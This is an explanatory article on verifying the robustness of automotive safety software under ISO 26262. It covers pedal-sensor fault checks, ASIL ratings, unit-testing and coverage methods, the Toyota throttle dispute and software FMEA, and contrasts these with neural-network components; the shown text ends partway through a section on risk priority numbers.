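# Robustness verification of safety-critical car software, and what carries over to neural networks

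## What robustness means for a software module in a car

Robustness verification of car software means showing that a vehicle's safety-related programs behave acceptably when their inputs are wrong, the hardware under them fails or conditions are extreme. These programs run on electronic control units (ECUs), embedded computers that each handle one or more vehicle functions, such as braking or propulsion. Car makers have established verification methods, most of them designed for programs that engineers specify first and then write by hand. Engineers instead train some newer car software on examples, usually as a neural network, and some of the established methods suit it better than others. The reasons are easiest to see in a module that doesn't use a neural network.

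### A routine that reads a pedal

In a car with electronic throttle control, no cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the engine or motor. A sensor turns the pedal's position into a voltage, an ECU turns the voltage into a number, and a piece of software turns the number into a pedal position, which other software uses to work out how much torque to request. A unit is the smallest part of the software that engineers test on its own, and a module is one or more units that together perform a function. The software that computes the pedal position is a module of perhaps a page of code.

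Pedals of this kind commonly carry two sensors. Many manufacturers scale them so that one output is twice the other. *EDR accelerator pedal data can be wrong* (2023) explains that this fixed ratio makes sensor faults easy to detect with a simple algorithm. In the test values from *Accelerator pedal sensor*, a workshop guide by the parts maker HELLA, for example, one channel rises from 0.15 volts with the pedal released to 2.3 volts with it pressed, and the other rises from 0.23 to 4.66 volts. The ratio is almost two at full travel but only about one and a half at rest. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance for the comparison so that it doesn't flag a healthy pedal as faulty.

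In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020) analysed what can go wrong with accelerator control in an electric car. An out-of-range value is easy to detect. A broken wire or a short circuit can drive the signal to a voltage that no pedal position produces, and a single comparison catches it. A late message is harder to detect, because the sensor reports too seldom and the module keeps using a reading that was correct a moment ago. A correct reading can also be corrupted in memory. A cosmic ray or other energetic particle can flip a bit in a chip, and flipping the top bit of a ten-bit reading moves the apparent pedal position by half the measuring range.

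If both pedal channels drift together, each can stay in range and the ratio between them can still look right, so checks on range and ratio can miss the problem. During an investigation of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, NASA engineers examined hypothetical pairs of faults that would put both pedal signals inside the normal operating band, though they could examine only the pairs that someone had thought of. Quality Digest reported that they found no electronic flaw capable of producing the large throttle openings in question, and that sticking pedals and floor mats remained the only known causes.

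Becker and colleagues distinguish between valid and correct values, which is useful beyond pedals too. A value is *valid* if it belongs to the permitted set, and *correct* if it is the right member of that set. Two volts on the first channel is valid, but badly incorrect if the driver's foot is off the pedal. The module can check validity from the value alone, but to check correctness it has to compare the value with something else, such as the other sensor's reading or the readings just before.

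### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish three stages of such a problem. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. An *error* is a discrepancy between a value in the system and the true or specified value. A *failure* is the loss of a function that the part should perform. When a particle flips a bit in the stored pedal reading, the damaged memory cell is the fault, the wrong pedal position is the error, and the module fails when it passes that position on.

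In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie calls the step from fault to error *activation*, the step from error to failure *propagation*, and the step by which one part's failure becomes a fault in the larger system *causation*. A mistake in a branch of code that never runs stays a fault and does no harm. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), describes the same sequence, in which a component's failure is a fault of the vehicle function that contains it. Engineers can interrupt the sequence at any stage. The comparison of the two pedal channels is a *safety mechanism*, a function that detects faults or keeps the vehicle in a safe state when they occur. In the example design by Becker and colleagues, the loss of one pedal sensor makes the car respond more slowly to the pedal and lights an amber warning. If both sensors fail, the car shows a red warning and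 keeps moving at a limited speed without pedal input.

Faults are also classified by cause. *Systematic* faults come from a mistake in the design or specification, so every car built to that design has them. *Random hardware* faults strike individual parts at unpredictable times, as when a solder joint cracks or a transistor burns out. Hardware can have both kinds, but software has only systematic faults because it does not wear out. Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware faults and compare it with a numerical target. No comparable rate exists for mistakes in code, so ISO 26262 relies on disciplined development to keep them few.

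Faults also differ in how long they last. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary based on ISO 26262, lists permanent, intermittent and transient faults. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often in a part that is about to break. A test run while the fault is absent will miss it.

### One word, two questions

Robustness is the degree to which a software component works correctly with invalid inputs or under stressful conditions. Engineering glossaries have used this definition since at least 1990, and *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, uses it too. For the pedal module, it covers readings outside the valid range, a processor that falls behind, and a drop in supply voltage. In each case the right response is short enough to write down, such as rejecting the reading, switching to a safe fallback,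 or warning the driver.

People who work on machine learning (ML) usually mean something else. The definition in the standard ISO 25059, which the software-quality site arc42 reproduces, is the degree to which an AI system can keep its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". Nobody can demonstrate that much, and practical definitions add limits. For Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, the system must stay safe under expected variations and disturbances within its operating conditions. The robustness of an ML component is, accordingly, the degree to which a trained model keeps its required performance as its inputs vary within stated bounds. ("Performance" here means how often the answers are right; to a software engineer, as arc42 notes, it usually means speed.)

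For the pedal module, robustness concerns what happens when an input is bad. For a network that recognises road signs, the input is usually a valid photograph, perhaps taken at dusk or with snow on the sign, and robustness concerns whether the answer is still right. The network accepts any grid of pixels of the expected size, even random noise, and computes an answer for it. It can therefore run for years without crashing and still misread signs in the rain. A network that reads wet signs well may also report a nonsense answer with high confidence when the camera's cable works loose. A car maker has to check both how the network handles bad inputs and whether it answers correctly on valid ones, since evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

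### From a hazard to a software requirement

How much evidence a car maker needs depends on what the software could do to people. Under ISO 26262 the analysis starts at the level of the whole vehicle, with hazards. Becker and colleagues identified seven for their electric car, among them uncontrolled propulsion: the car accelerates when nobody has asked it to. Analysts then rate each hazard in concrete driving situations, on three scales:

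- *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- *Severity*, from S0 to S3, is how badly people would be hurt.
- *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

One example is uncontrolled propulsion at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, with good visibility on a good road. Becker and colleagues judge that cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in these driving conditions, so the exposure rating is E4. The likely crash is a rear-end collision or a run off the road into an object. The chance of injuries in the two worst grades of the medical scale is more than 10 percent, so the severity rating is S3. The driver's natural reaction is to brake, and in a rear-wheel-drive car at that speed the situation is hard to control, so the controllability rating is C3.

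A table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. When all three classes are 1 or higher, the level depends only on their sum. Ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower sum gives "QM" (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality process is enough. Here the sum is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. In a front-wheel-drive car, which the analysts consider easier to control (C2), the same situation would be rated ASIL C, but a hazard has to take its worst rating.

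ASIL ratings are less certain than they look. Becker and colleagues found that different analysts gave some hazards different ratings. Crash databases give statistics on severity, but nobody publishes any on controllability. Because the table in effect adds the classes together, a disagreement of one class on one scale can change the result by a whole ASIL.

Each hazard then gets a *safety goal*, a requirement on the whole vehicle that carries the hazard's ASIL. The goal for uncontrolled propulsion, rated ASIL D, is to control any unrequested acceleration that exceeds a set strength for longer than a set time. The study leaves both numbers to the manufacturer. Engineers break the goal down into requirements on parts of the system, which inherit its ASIL. One of the study's 202 example requirements, also rated ASIL D, is that the powertrain controller must check the pedal input for validity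 and correctness. At the lowest level, a software requirement might be that if the two pedal channels disagree by more than a stated tolerance for more than a stated number of milliseconds, the software must limit how fast torque may rise and switch on the amber light. This is specific enough for a programmer to implement and a tester to check, and the ASIL determines which methods the standard's tables recommend for both tasks.

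ISO 26262 arranges these steps in a V. Engineers move down the left arm as they design the system in increasing detail, then up the right arm as they check each level of the design with a matching test.

| Design step, going down | Matching check, going up |
|---|---|
| Safety goals for the vehicle | Validation in the vehicle |
| Software safety requirements | Tests of the complete embedded software |
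| Software architecture | Tests of units working together |
| Design and code of each unit | Tests of each unit alone |

On the way down the left arm, engineers also verify each step against the one above it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) points out that this assumes a complete specification of the safety requirements at every level. A specification defines what the component must do for every input in a class. The assumption is reasonable for the pedal module, because two ten-bit readings make about a million possible pairs, and a short rule about ranges and ratios specifies what the module should do for each.

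### Software that engineers train

We have no such rule for recognising a stop sign or a pedestrian. For a grey image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 2,400 digits. People sort such images easily but cannot write down a rule that covers every case, so learning from examples is attractive.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the results. To train the network, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with most of those answers. The engineers then measure how often the network is wrong on test examples that were not used in training. For any realistic driving task, this error rate is above zero. An *ML component*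 is a software part whose behaviour comes from a model trained in this way.

Salay and Czarnecki concede that ordinary programs also have an error rate in a sense, because they contain bugs. But a bug in the pedal module is in particular lines of code, which a reviewer can compare with a requirement. A large network may have hundreds of millions of weights, as Borg and colleagues note, and no single weight implements "detect pedestrians". Retraining the network to fix one mistake can introduce another.

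Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training examples cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers inputs that nobody has yet seen, whereas a set of examples is always incomplete and is not guaranteed to be representative. Dangerous situations are rare on the road, so they tend to be rare in the data. Road conditions also change after the data is collected.

### When nothing is broken

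A sign detector can miss a stop sign in fog even though the camera works, the memory is intact, and the program runs exactly as its developers built it. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) defines failure broadly enough to cover this case. A system can fail because it departs from its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Automotive engineers call the fog example a *functional insufficiency*, a limit of the intended function that can cause harm although nothing is broken. A *malfunction*, by contrast, is a departure from the intended behaviour, such as the surge that follows a flipped bit in the pedal reading.

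Three standards divide the ground between them:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, and leaves their nominal performance aside.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, chiefly in functions that depend on sensing the surroundings.
- ISO/PAS 8800, in full ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both for the parts of a vehicle system that use AI.

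Modules that use AI can fall under different standards. An engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because it does not have to perceive the road. The detector that fails in fog falls under both.

Methods for producing evidence of robustness differ in how much engineers must already know about correct behaviour. Some testers feed a program random or malformed inputs and, as the overview *Robustness testing* explains, mostly count it as robust if it neither crashes nor hangs. They need no *oracle*, or source of right answers. Comparing two pedal channels requires knowing the proper ratio between them and an acceptable tolerance. To judge whether a detector coped with a snow-covered stop sign, a tester needs the right answer for that image, and a claim about all such images also requires specifying which images belong to the class.

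## ISO 26262 Part 6: the methods required of safety-related software

For hand-written software, written requirements define the right answers. Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, last revised in December 2018, covers how engineers produce these requirements, write code to meet them and test the result. It is 57 pages long, and most of its practical guidance is in fifteen tables. These list methods and topics and show how strongly ISO recommends each one at each ASIL.

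### Robustness in requirements and code

Under clause 6.4.1, engineers derive the software safety requirements by identifying the software functions and properties whose failure could violate a safety requirement of the wider system. ISO's examples of such properties include "robustness against erroneous inputs", fault tolerance, and freedom from interference (one function cannot disturb another). Under clause 6.4.2, engineers also consider matters such as timing limits, external interfaces, and every operating mode and the transitions between them. For the pedal module, that means deciding what it reports in the first milliseconds after start-up, before either sensor has delivered a reading.

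The phrase about erroneous inputs is in an example, and under clause 4.2 notes and examples are only guidance. So clause 6.4.1 doesn't oblige a company to protect every unit against every bad input. The duty arises when engineers conclude that a particular bad input could do harm and write a requirement about it. Clause 8, on the design and coding of units, is stricter because it requires source code to be robust. Its examples are methods to prevent execution errors, division by zero and implausible values, though someone still has to decide which pedal readings are implausible.

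Table 1 covers the company's coding guidelines. One of its nine topics is defensive implementation, which ISO recommends at ASIL A and B and highly recommends at C and D. A footnote gives three examples:

- Check a divisor before dividing. If the pedal module divides one channel by the other to get their ratio, a broken wire can turn the divisor into zero, and on some processors that stops the program.
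- Check that the function making a call is the one that should be making it.
- Use the "default" branch of a switch statement to catch errors. A switch picks one of several pieces of code according to a value, say 1 to 4 for the gear selector's positions. If a flipped bit turns the stored value into 6, none of the four cases applies, and the default branch can report the fault.

Four other topics carry the top rating at every ASIL: low complexity, strong typing, naming conventions and a restricted subset of the programming language. The subset excludes constructs that compilers may interpret differently or that easily lead to mistakes. In C, for example, a programmer who types one equals sign instead of two in a condition overwrites the variable instead of comparing it, and the compiler accepts the line. ISO names MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for C, as a suitable guideline.

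The 2011 edition also had a table of mechanisms for handling errors that the software has detected. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) uses this table to explain the ratings. At ASIL C the standard highly recommended only graceful degradation, in which the system gives up some functions to keep others, and at ASIL D it also highly recommended independent parallel redundancy. In 2018 ISO dropped the table and moved the mechanisms into explanatory notes, so the choice now depends more on the company's own safety analysis.

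### How to read the tables

Each row of a table gives a method or topic and its rating for each of the four ASILs. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means that ISO makes no recommendation for or against. For example, a walk-through, in which a programmer takes colleagues through the code informally, has "++" at ASIL A and "o" at C and D. At C and D, ISO prefers an inspection, a more formal review, but a team may hold walk-throughs as well.

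Rows numbered 1, 2, 3 in the leftmost column are *consecutive* entries, and all the recommended and highly recommended ones apply. Rows numbered 1a, 1b, 1c are *alternative* entries, from which the company chooses "an appropriate combination" and should prefer the higher-rated ones. In both cases the company may use methods that the table doesn't list, but it must then give a rationale for why its selection satisfies the table's requirement. For alternative entries, even a single method can be enough if the rationale holds.

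The fourteen methods for verifying a software unit are labelled 1a to 1n, which marks them all as alternatives. A company could therefore leave out fault injection on an ASIL D unit, although the table rates it "++". It might argue that the unit contains no error-handling code to exercise, and that a proof and a full set of interface tests already cover every input. Readers easily miss this. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* says an ASIL D system would "require" the redundancy, although the rows for it were alternatives too.

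Part 6 is thus less of a checklist than it looks, but companies have a reason to treat it as one. Under a note in clause 4.3, a rationale based on the listed methods is sufficient, so a company has little to argue unless it departs from the table, in which case it has to persuade an assessor. Tool makers cater to companies that follow the table. For example, Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook for the SCADE modelling and testing tools, has an appendix that matches the tools to the 2018 edition clause by clause.

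The rule for departing from a requirement is stricter than the rule for replacing a method. A company that claims compliance must meet every requirement unless it has shown that the requirement doesn't apply or has a rationale for not complying, which must be evaluated under the management rules in Part 2. So a team may replace branch tests with something better if it can justify the change, but it can't skip unit verification without meeting one of these conditions.

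### Tests of units, of groups of units and of the whole program

In the 2011 edition, as Salay and Czarnecki quote it, clause 8, on design and coding, listed reviews and static analysis of unit code in a separate table. The 2018 edition merges them with the unit tests in clause 9. Clause 10 covers integration, in which engineers combine units and check that they work together. Clause 11 covers the finished embedded software, which engineers run on the real ECU, often connected to a simulator of the rest of the car. Five kinds of test recur in these clauses.

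*Requirements-based tests* check that the software meets its written requirements. If the torque limit must start within 50 milliseconds of a disagreement between the pedal channels, the tester makes the channels disagree and times the response. *Interface tests* check the values that pass between software units, including their ranges and physical units. They can catch an error where one module sends pedal travel as a percentage and another reads it as a fraction between 0 and 1.

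*Fault injection* means deliberately introducing faults to see whether the system detects and tolerates them. At unit level, a tester may corrupt a variable or a processor register, or change the code itself. The method is especially important for defensive code. If the rest of the program works, no ordinary input can reach the default branch of the gear switch, so the tester has to inject a fault to test that branch.

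*Resource usage evaluation* checks whether the software has enough processor time and memory in the worst case. It covers the "stressful conditions" half of the definition of robustness. For example, a pedal routine that must run every ten milliseconds might usually take two milliseconds, but take twelve when several interrupts arrive together. Testers also watch the stack, the part of memory where the program keeps temporary data for each function that is still running. If the stack overflows, it overwrites the memory next to it.

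*Back-to-back tests* apply when engineers first build the function as an executable model and then turn it into code, by hand or with a code generator. The tester feeds the same inputs to both and compares the outputs. Small differences are normal, because the ECU may use whole numbers where the model uses decimals, so the team has to set a tolerance beforehand. Agreement shows that the translation is faithful, but the test doesn't reveal mistakes in the model, because the code reproduces them.

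The tables in the 2018 edition rate these methods differently at each stage. The following shows the lowest ASIL at which each method is rated "++".

| Method | Unit (Table 7) | Integration (Table 10) | Embedded software (Table 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | A | A | A |
| Interface test | A | A | not listed |
| Fault injection test | D | C | D |
| Resource usage evaluation | D | A | not listed |
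| Back-to-back comparison | C | C | not listed |

Parasoft and Rapita Systems, which both make testing tools, give different ratings for fault injection. Both ratings are in the standard, but for different stages of testing. Parasoft lists the method as highly recommended from ASIL C in a discussion of unit testing, but cites clause 10.4.2 of the 2018 edition, which is about integration. Rapita Systems lists it as highly recommended only at ASIL D and cites requirement 9.4.2, which is about units, though it attributes its ratings to a "Table 12" that is about coverage in both published editions. The difference in stage also explains why Parasoft lists resource usage as highly recommended at every ASIL and Rapita Systems only at D. Table numbers add to the confusion, because Table 10 listed the unit tests in 2011 and now lists the integration methods.

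In the 2018 edition, fault injection is highly recommended at ASIL D for units (Table 7), at ASIL C and D for integration (Table 10), and at ASIL D for the embedded software (Table 14). It is recommended at all lower levels.

### Choosing the inputs

A computer could test the pedal module on all of its roughly one million input pairs, but most units have far more possible inputs, and many also store values from earlier readings. Table 8 therefore lists four ways to derive a manageable set of unit tests, and later tables repeat them for the other stages.

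The first method is to analyse the requirements and write at least one test for each. The second is to divide the inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups that the software should treat alike. Suppose a requirement accepts readings from 100 to 900 on a scale of 0 to 1,023. The three classes are then readings that are too low, acceptable and too high, and the values 50, 500 and 1,000 could represent them.

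The third way, *boundary value* analysis, adds tests at the edges: 99 and 100, 900 and 901, and the extremes 0 and 1,023. Programmers often write "less than" when they mean "less than or equal to". A unit with that mistake at the upper limit handles 50, 500 and 1,000 correctly and gets only 900 wrong. The standard recommends both equivalence classes and boundary values at ASIL A and highly recommends them from ASIL B upwards.

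The fourth method, *error guessing*, is rated "+" at every ASIL for units. An experienced tester thinks of what has gone wrong before, such as a sensor that freezes at a plausible value or a time counter that reaches its maximum and restarts from zero. Of the four methods, it depends most on the tester and is the most likely to find a bad input that the requirements never mentioned. For the embedded software, ISO adds the analysis of operational use cases, where a tester might start from what a driver does during an emergency stop on a hill.

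### Structural coverage, and a decision with three conditions

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Table 9 lists three versions for units. *Statement coverage* is the share of statements the tests have run. *Branch coverage* is the share of branches they have taken, so full coverage of an "if" needs one case where the condition holds and one where it doesn't. The strictest version is *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, which aviation software engineers used before the car industry did. MC/DC requires tests in which each elementary condition takes both values and is shown to change the outcome of the whole decision on its own.

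Statement coverage is highly recommended at ASIL A and B, branch coverage from B upwards, and MC/DC only at D.

Suppose the pedal module must limit torque when the car is in gear (A) and either the two channels disagree (B) or the latest reading is too old (C). In logical form the decision is *A and (B or C)*. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, and four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: in gear | B: channels disagree | C: reading too old | Limit torque? |
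|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that A alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests. For ten conditions, 11 tests can be enough, whereas testing every combination takes 1,024.

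Weaker coverage would miss mistakes. Test 1 alone runs every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together take both branches. If the programmer had forgotten the third condition and written *A and B*, tests 1, 2 and 3 would all pass, and only test 4 would show that an old reading has no effect.

Even full MC/DC can miss an error in a decision this short. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets, so the computer evaluates *(A and B) or C*. All four tests still give the expected answers, and they also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, since each condition still changes the outcome on its own. The two versions differ only when the car is out of gear and the reading is too old, which none of the four tests covers. Setting only C true in test 2 would have exposed the mistake. Here the mistake is harmless because it only limits torque in a car that is out of gear, but the same mistake in another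 decision might not be.

Coverage also doesn't show when necessary code is missing. If nobody considered that both pedal channels could drift together, the program has no condition for it, and the tests can cover every existing condition without testing for that drift. ISO expects engineers to derive tests from the requirements first, then use coverage to find what those tests missed. A gap may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that some code serves no purpose. Part 6 sets no target percentage. If the team judges its coverage insufficient, it adds tests or gives a rationale, for instance that a defensive branch can't run unless the hardware fails.

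Integration testing uses coarser measures. Function coverage is the share of functions that have run, and call coverage is the share of calls between functions that have been made. Achieving MC/DC for every decision in a fully assembled program would take a great deal of work, and unit tests should already have covered those decisions.

### Activities without a failure rate

None of these tables gives a probability of failure, so a company can apply every method highly recommended at ASIL D and still have no figure for how often its pedal software will fail. Critics object that ISO rewards activity without measuring the result. Clause 4.3 does little to rebut them, since ISO writes there that the methods contribute to "the level of confidence in achieving compliance" with a requirement, which is not the same as a low accident rate.

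Defenders reply that design faults have no natural failure rate. Random hardware faults do, and Part 5 sets a target for them of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at ASIL D. A design fault such as a missing bracket, by contrast, is in every copy of the program from the first day, and the same inputs in the same state always produce the same wrong answer.

The reply is correct about the code alone. But once cars are on the road, traffic and weather supply the triggering inputs at irregular times, so the software in that fleet does fail at some average rate. Nobody can measure such a low rate before the cars go on sale. If failures come at random with an average rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95 percent confident that λ is below one in 100 million, testers need about 300 million hours without a failure. That would take one car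 running day and night about 34,000 years, or a thousand cars about 34 years.

A fleet can accumulate such numbers, and Part 8 allows what ISO calls a "proven in use argument", in which a company relies on the service record of a product already on the road. For ASIL D, the existing rules require about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, which gives 70 percent confidence in a rate below one per billion hours. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would reach that in three years. However, the record counts only for the same software in the same kind of use, so hours driven before a software update may no longer count. ISO therefore relies on method and discipline for new code. The objection is right that no table shows how much MC/DC, for example, reduces failures in the field, so the differences between ASILs rest on expert judgement.

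### The Toyota throttle dispute

Toyota's electronic throttle software, as used in the 2005 Camry, is the best-known case of outside experts examining safety-related production code and disagreeing about it. ISO 26262 did not exist yet, so Toyota could not have violated it, but the dispute was about the same properties that Part 6 covers.

NASA's engineers spent about ten months on their study for NHTSA, published in 2011. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's source code with several static analysis tools and built models of parts of the software. They found no electronic flaw that could cause the large throttle openings. However, they cautioned that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that the lack of a proven electronic cause didn't show that there was none.

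The plaintiffs presented their case in October 2013, in the Oklahoma trial *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007 a 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit and crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing the passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer whose team had studied the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single flipped bit in memory could stop the task that set the throttle angle and ran several of the safety checks. The watchdog, a mechanism meant to detect when software stops working, did not detect that this task had stopped. When testers deliberately stopped the task in a real Camry, they lost control of the throttle, and the driver might have had to lift the foot fully off the brake before a backup reacted.

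Barr also considered the function that computed the throttle angle too complex to test. He said the stack could become 94 percent full, compared with Toyota's estimate of 41 percent. The 94 percent figure excluded recursion, in which a function calls itself and uses more stack each time. According to Barr, NASA had believed that the main processor's memory detected and corrected flipped bits, but in the 2005 Camry it did not.

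Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Nobody had found a flipped bit in the crashed car, and a fault of that kind would leave no trace once the ignition was off. The jury held Toyota liable and awarded 3 million dollars in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not on the evidence about one crash, so its verdict doesn't establish that software caused the other reported cases.

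The strongest evidence supports a narrower claim, that the software tolerated one kind of hardware fault badly. Barr's side showed this by fault injection, and NASA's failure to find a cause doesn't contradict it. It is still unknown whether this ever happened to a customer. Several methods in the 2018 edition are directly relevant to the weaknesses Barr described: low complexity in Table 1, a design rule against recursion, evaluation of stack use, and fault injection on the embedded software. Fault injection could also have supplied part of the missing failure rate, because bits flip at a natural rate and a tester can measure what share of those flips the safety mechanisms catch.

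### Where the third edition stands

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and marked Part 6 for revision on 24 July 2025. A third edition of the whole series is under way, and public records show that its parts are not all at the same stage.

National standards bodies can vote and comment on the draft of Part 8 until early January 2027, in a twelve-week ballot that ISO opened on 14 October 2026. The ballot on Part 5, the hardware volume, opened the same day. The British standards body, BSI, lists Parts 7 and 9 as open for public comment from that date too on its committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, and is taking comments on Parts 3 and 12 until 7 December.

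Part 6 appears to be further behind. *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives 21 October 2024 as the start of the revision and lists Part 6 as a working draft, meaning experts are still writing the text. The Albanian standards body reproduces an ISO entry that lists a second working draft. Neither entry shows when it was last updated, so Part 6 may have joined the October ballots since.

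*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the testing company UL, put publication in 2027 at the earliest. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the consultancy Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028. But Omnex also puts the draft ballot in late 2027, a year after ISO opened the ballot for Part 8, so its timetable is doubtful at least for the parts already in ballot.

The machine-learning content of the new Part 6 is also undecided. At the start of the work, UL expected ISO to tailor the part to machine learning, extend its annex on software configuration and add guidelines on training data. In July 2026 Omnex reported about 300 comments on Part 6, more than on any other part. It still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in a network's behaviour, as a gap for the committees to close. Some of this material may end up in other standards.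 BSI lists two proposed standards on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO 8800-1 for concepts and ISO 8800-2 for general requirements.

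## The Software Robustness Verification Framework of 2021: failure analysis plus designed experiments

Requirements-based tests can check only written requirements. If nobody has specified what the pedal module should do when its readings arrive late, no such test covers that case, and engineers may discover the gap only when they connect the module to the rest of the car. *A Proposed Systematic Software Robustness Verification Framework (SRVF)* (Pandey, Kadekodi and colleagues, 2021), published by the engineering society SAE International, described a way to find such gaps earlier.

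They object that companies validate software modules by unit testing, which can overlook failures that appear only at system level. Each of these failures brings a new requirement, and the team has to design and test again. In an example from NASA's software engineering handbook, a program normally receives data in turn from 40 sources. If half of the sources drop out, each remaining source's turn comes twice as often, and new data may overwrite data the program hasn't processed yet. Every unit may still have passed its own tests at the normal rate.

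Engineers first carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of how each part can fail, the effects, and the team's response. They use it to complete the requirements. Then they test the whole system in a planned set of experiments, using methods popularized by the engineer Genichi Taguchi, to look for gaps that the analysis missed. Pandey and colleagues call the framework a recommended practice that doesn't supersede the industry's standards.

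Only the paper's abstract is openly available. It names the two methods but does not include an FMEA worksheet, a list of experimental factors or the number of test runs. The general literature, which is much older than the framework, explains how each method works.

### Software FMEA on the pedal module

Engineers first used FMEA on hardware parts such as valves and resistors. Software FMEA applies it to functions, modules and messages. Goddard (2000), in *Software FMEA techniques*, reported promising results from using it on the embedded software of car brakes, throttles and steering. Raheja (2005), in *Software FMEA*, blamed serious failures and product recalls on companies that left it out, and noted that nobody had yet standardised the method.

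Car makers and suppliers have had a common FMEA procedure since 2019, when the American industry group AIAG and the German industry association VDA published a joint handbook. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) applies its seven steps to software. For the pedal module they would go roughly like this:

1. *Planning.* The team sets the scope, say everything from the two sensor voltages to the pedal position that the module passes on.
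2. *Structure.* It lists the elements in that scope and the interfaces between them.
3. *Function.* It writes down what each element is for. One function of the module is to report the current pedal position every ten milliseconds.
4. *Failure.* It asks how each function can go wrong, and links each failure to a cause below it and an effect above it.
5. *Risk.* It rates each failure with the safeguards that already exist.
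6. *Optimisation.* It decides on further measures, names a person and a deadline for each, and rates the failure again afterwards.
7. *Documentation.* It records the results for managers and customers.

The fourth step takes the most thought, and NASA's handbook has prompts for it. A data item can be missing, out of range, out of sequence, overwritten or wrong. An event can end abnormally, fail to happen, follow the wrong logic, or come at the wrong time or in the wrong order. A team that goes through these nine prompts for each input and output is less likely to stop at the failures that come to mind first.

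Three rows of the resulting table might look like this. The scores are illustrative and run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. S is the severity of the effect, O is how often the cause occurs, and D is how hard the failure is to detect.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Existing check | S, O, D | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position too high | A bit flips after the module has compared the channels | Car accelerates unasked | None after the comparison | 10, 2, 8 | Store the position twice and compare the copies before use |
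| Position out of date | Sensor messages stop arriving | Car keeps pulling after the driver lifts off | Range and ratio, which an old reading passes | 10, 4, 7 | Reject readings older than a set age |
| False alarm | Tolerance too tight near the released position | Car responds slowly, amber light comes on | Road tests before sale | 5, 8, 4 | Use a wider tolerance near rest |

The three new requirements in the last column are the reason to do this analysis before anyone writes the code, because none of them follows from the module's basic task of turning two voltages into a position. *Usability and Scalability of Performing Software FMEA Integration with Software Architecture Design* (Han, 2025) proposes an eighth step, in which engineers trace the signals and variables behind each function so that they can link every countermeasure to a test.

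Real tables are much longer. In a 2019 study of accelerator control in hybrid cars, Becker and colleagues listed four failures for the pedal assembly alone: the system reads the position too high, reads it too low or receives it wrongly, or the pedal doesn't return to rest. They found 19 possible causes for each of the first three. For the whole accelerator system of one type of hybrid, they found 30 failures and 90 possible causes.

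VDA warns that FMEA doesn't guarantee completeness, because a team can only analyse the functions and states it knows about, and risks from unspecified states fall outside the analysis. NASA lists among its drawbacks that it is tedious and depends on what the analyst knows. NASA also notes that the analysis is most useful early, when requirements are still easy to change, but at that stage analysts have to guess at some of the components.

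Becker and colleagues also analysed the same hybrid with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts take each command in the system, ask when it would be dangerous, and look for anything that could lead to that, whereas an FMEA starts from the ways a component can fail. They found 1,104 causal factors. The two methods divide up causes differently, so this number isn't comparable with the 90 from the FMEA, but some of the factors are easy to miss in an FMEA. For instance, the powertrain controller might act on another system's request for more torque while the brake override is active, and every component could still be working as its designers intended. VDA describes fifteen methods of risk analysis and advises companies to combine them. An FMEA can therefore add requirements, but it can't provide the complete set that the framework aims to capture.

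### Which failure to fix first

For decades, teams ranked failures by the *risk priority number* (RPN), the product of the three scores:

RPN = S × O × D

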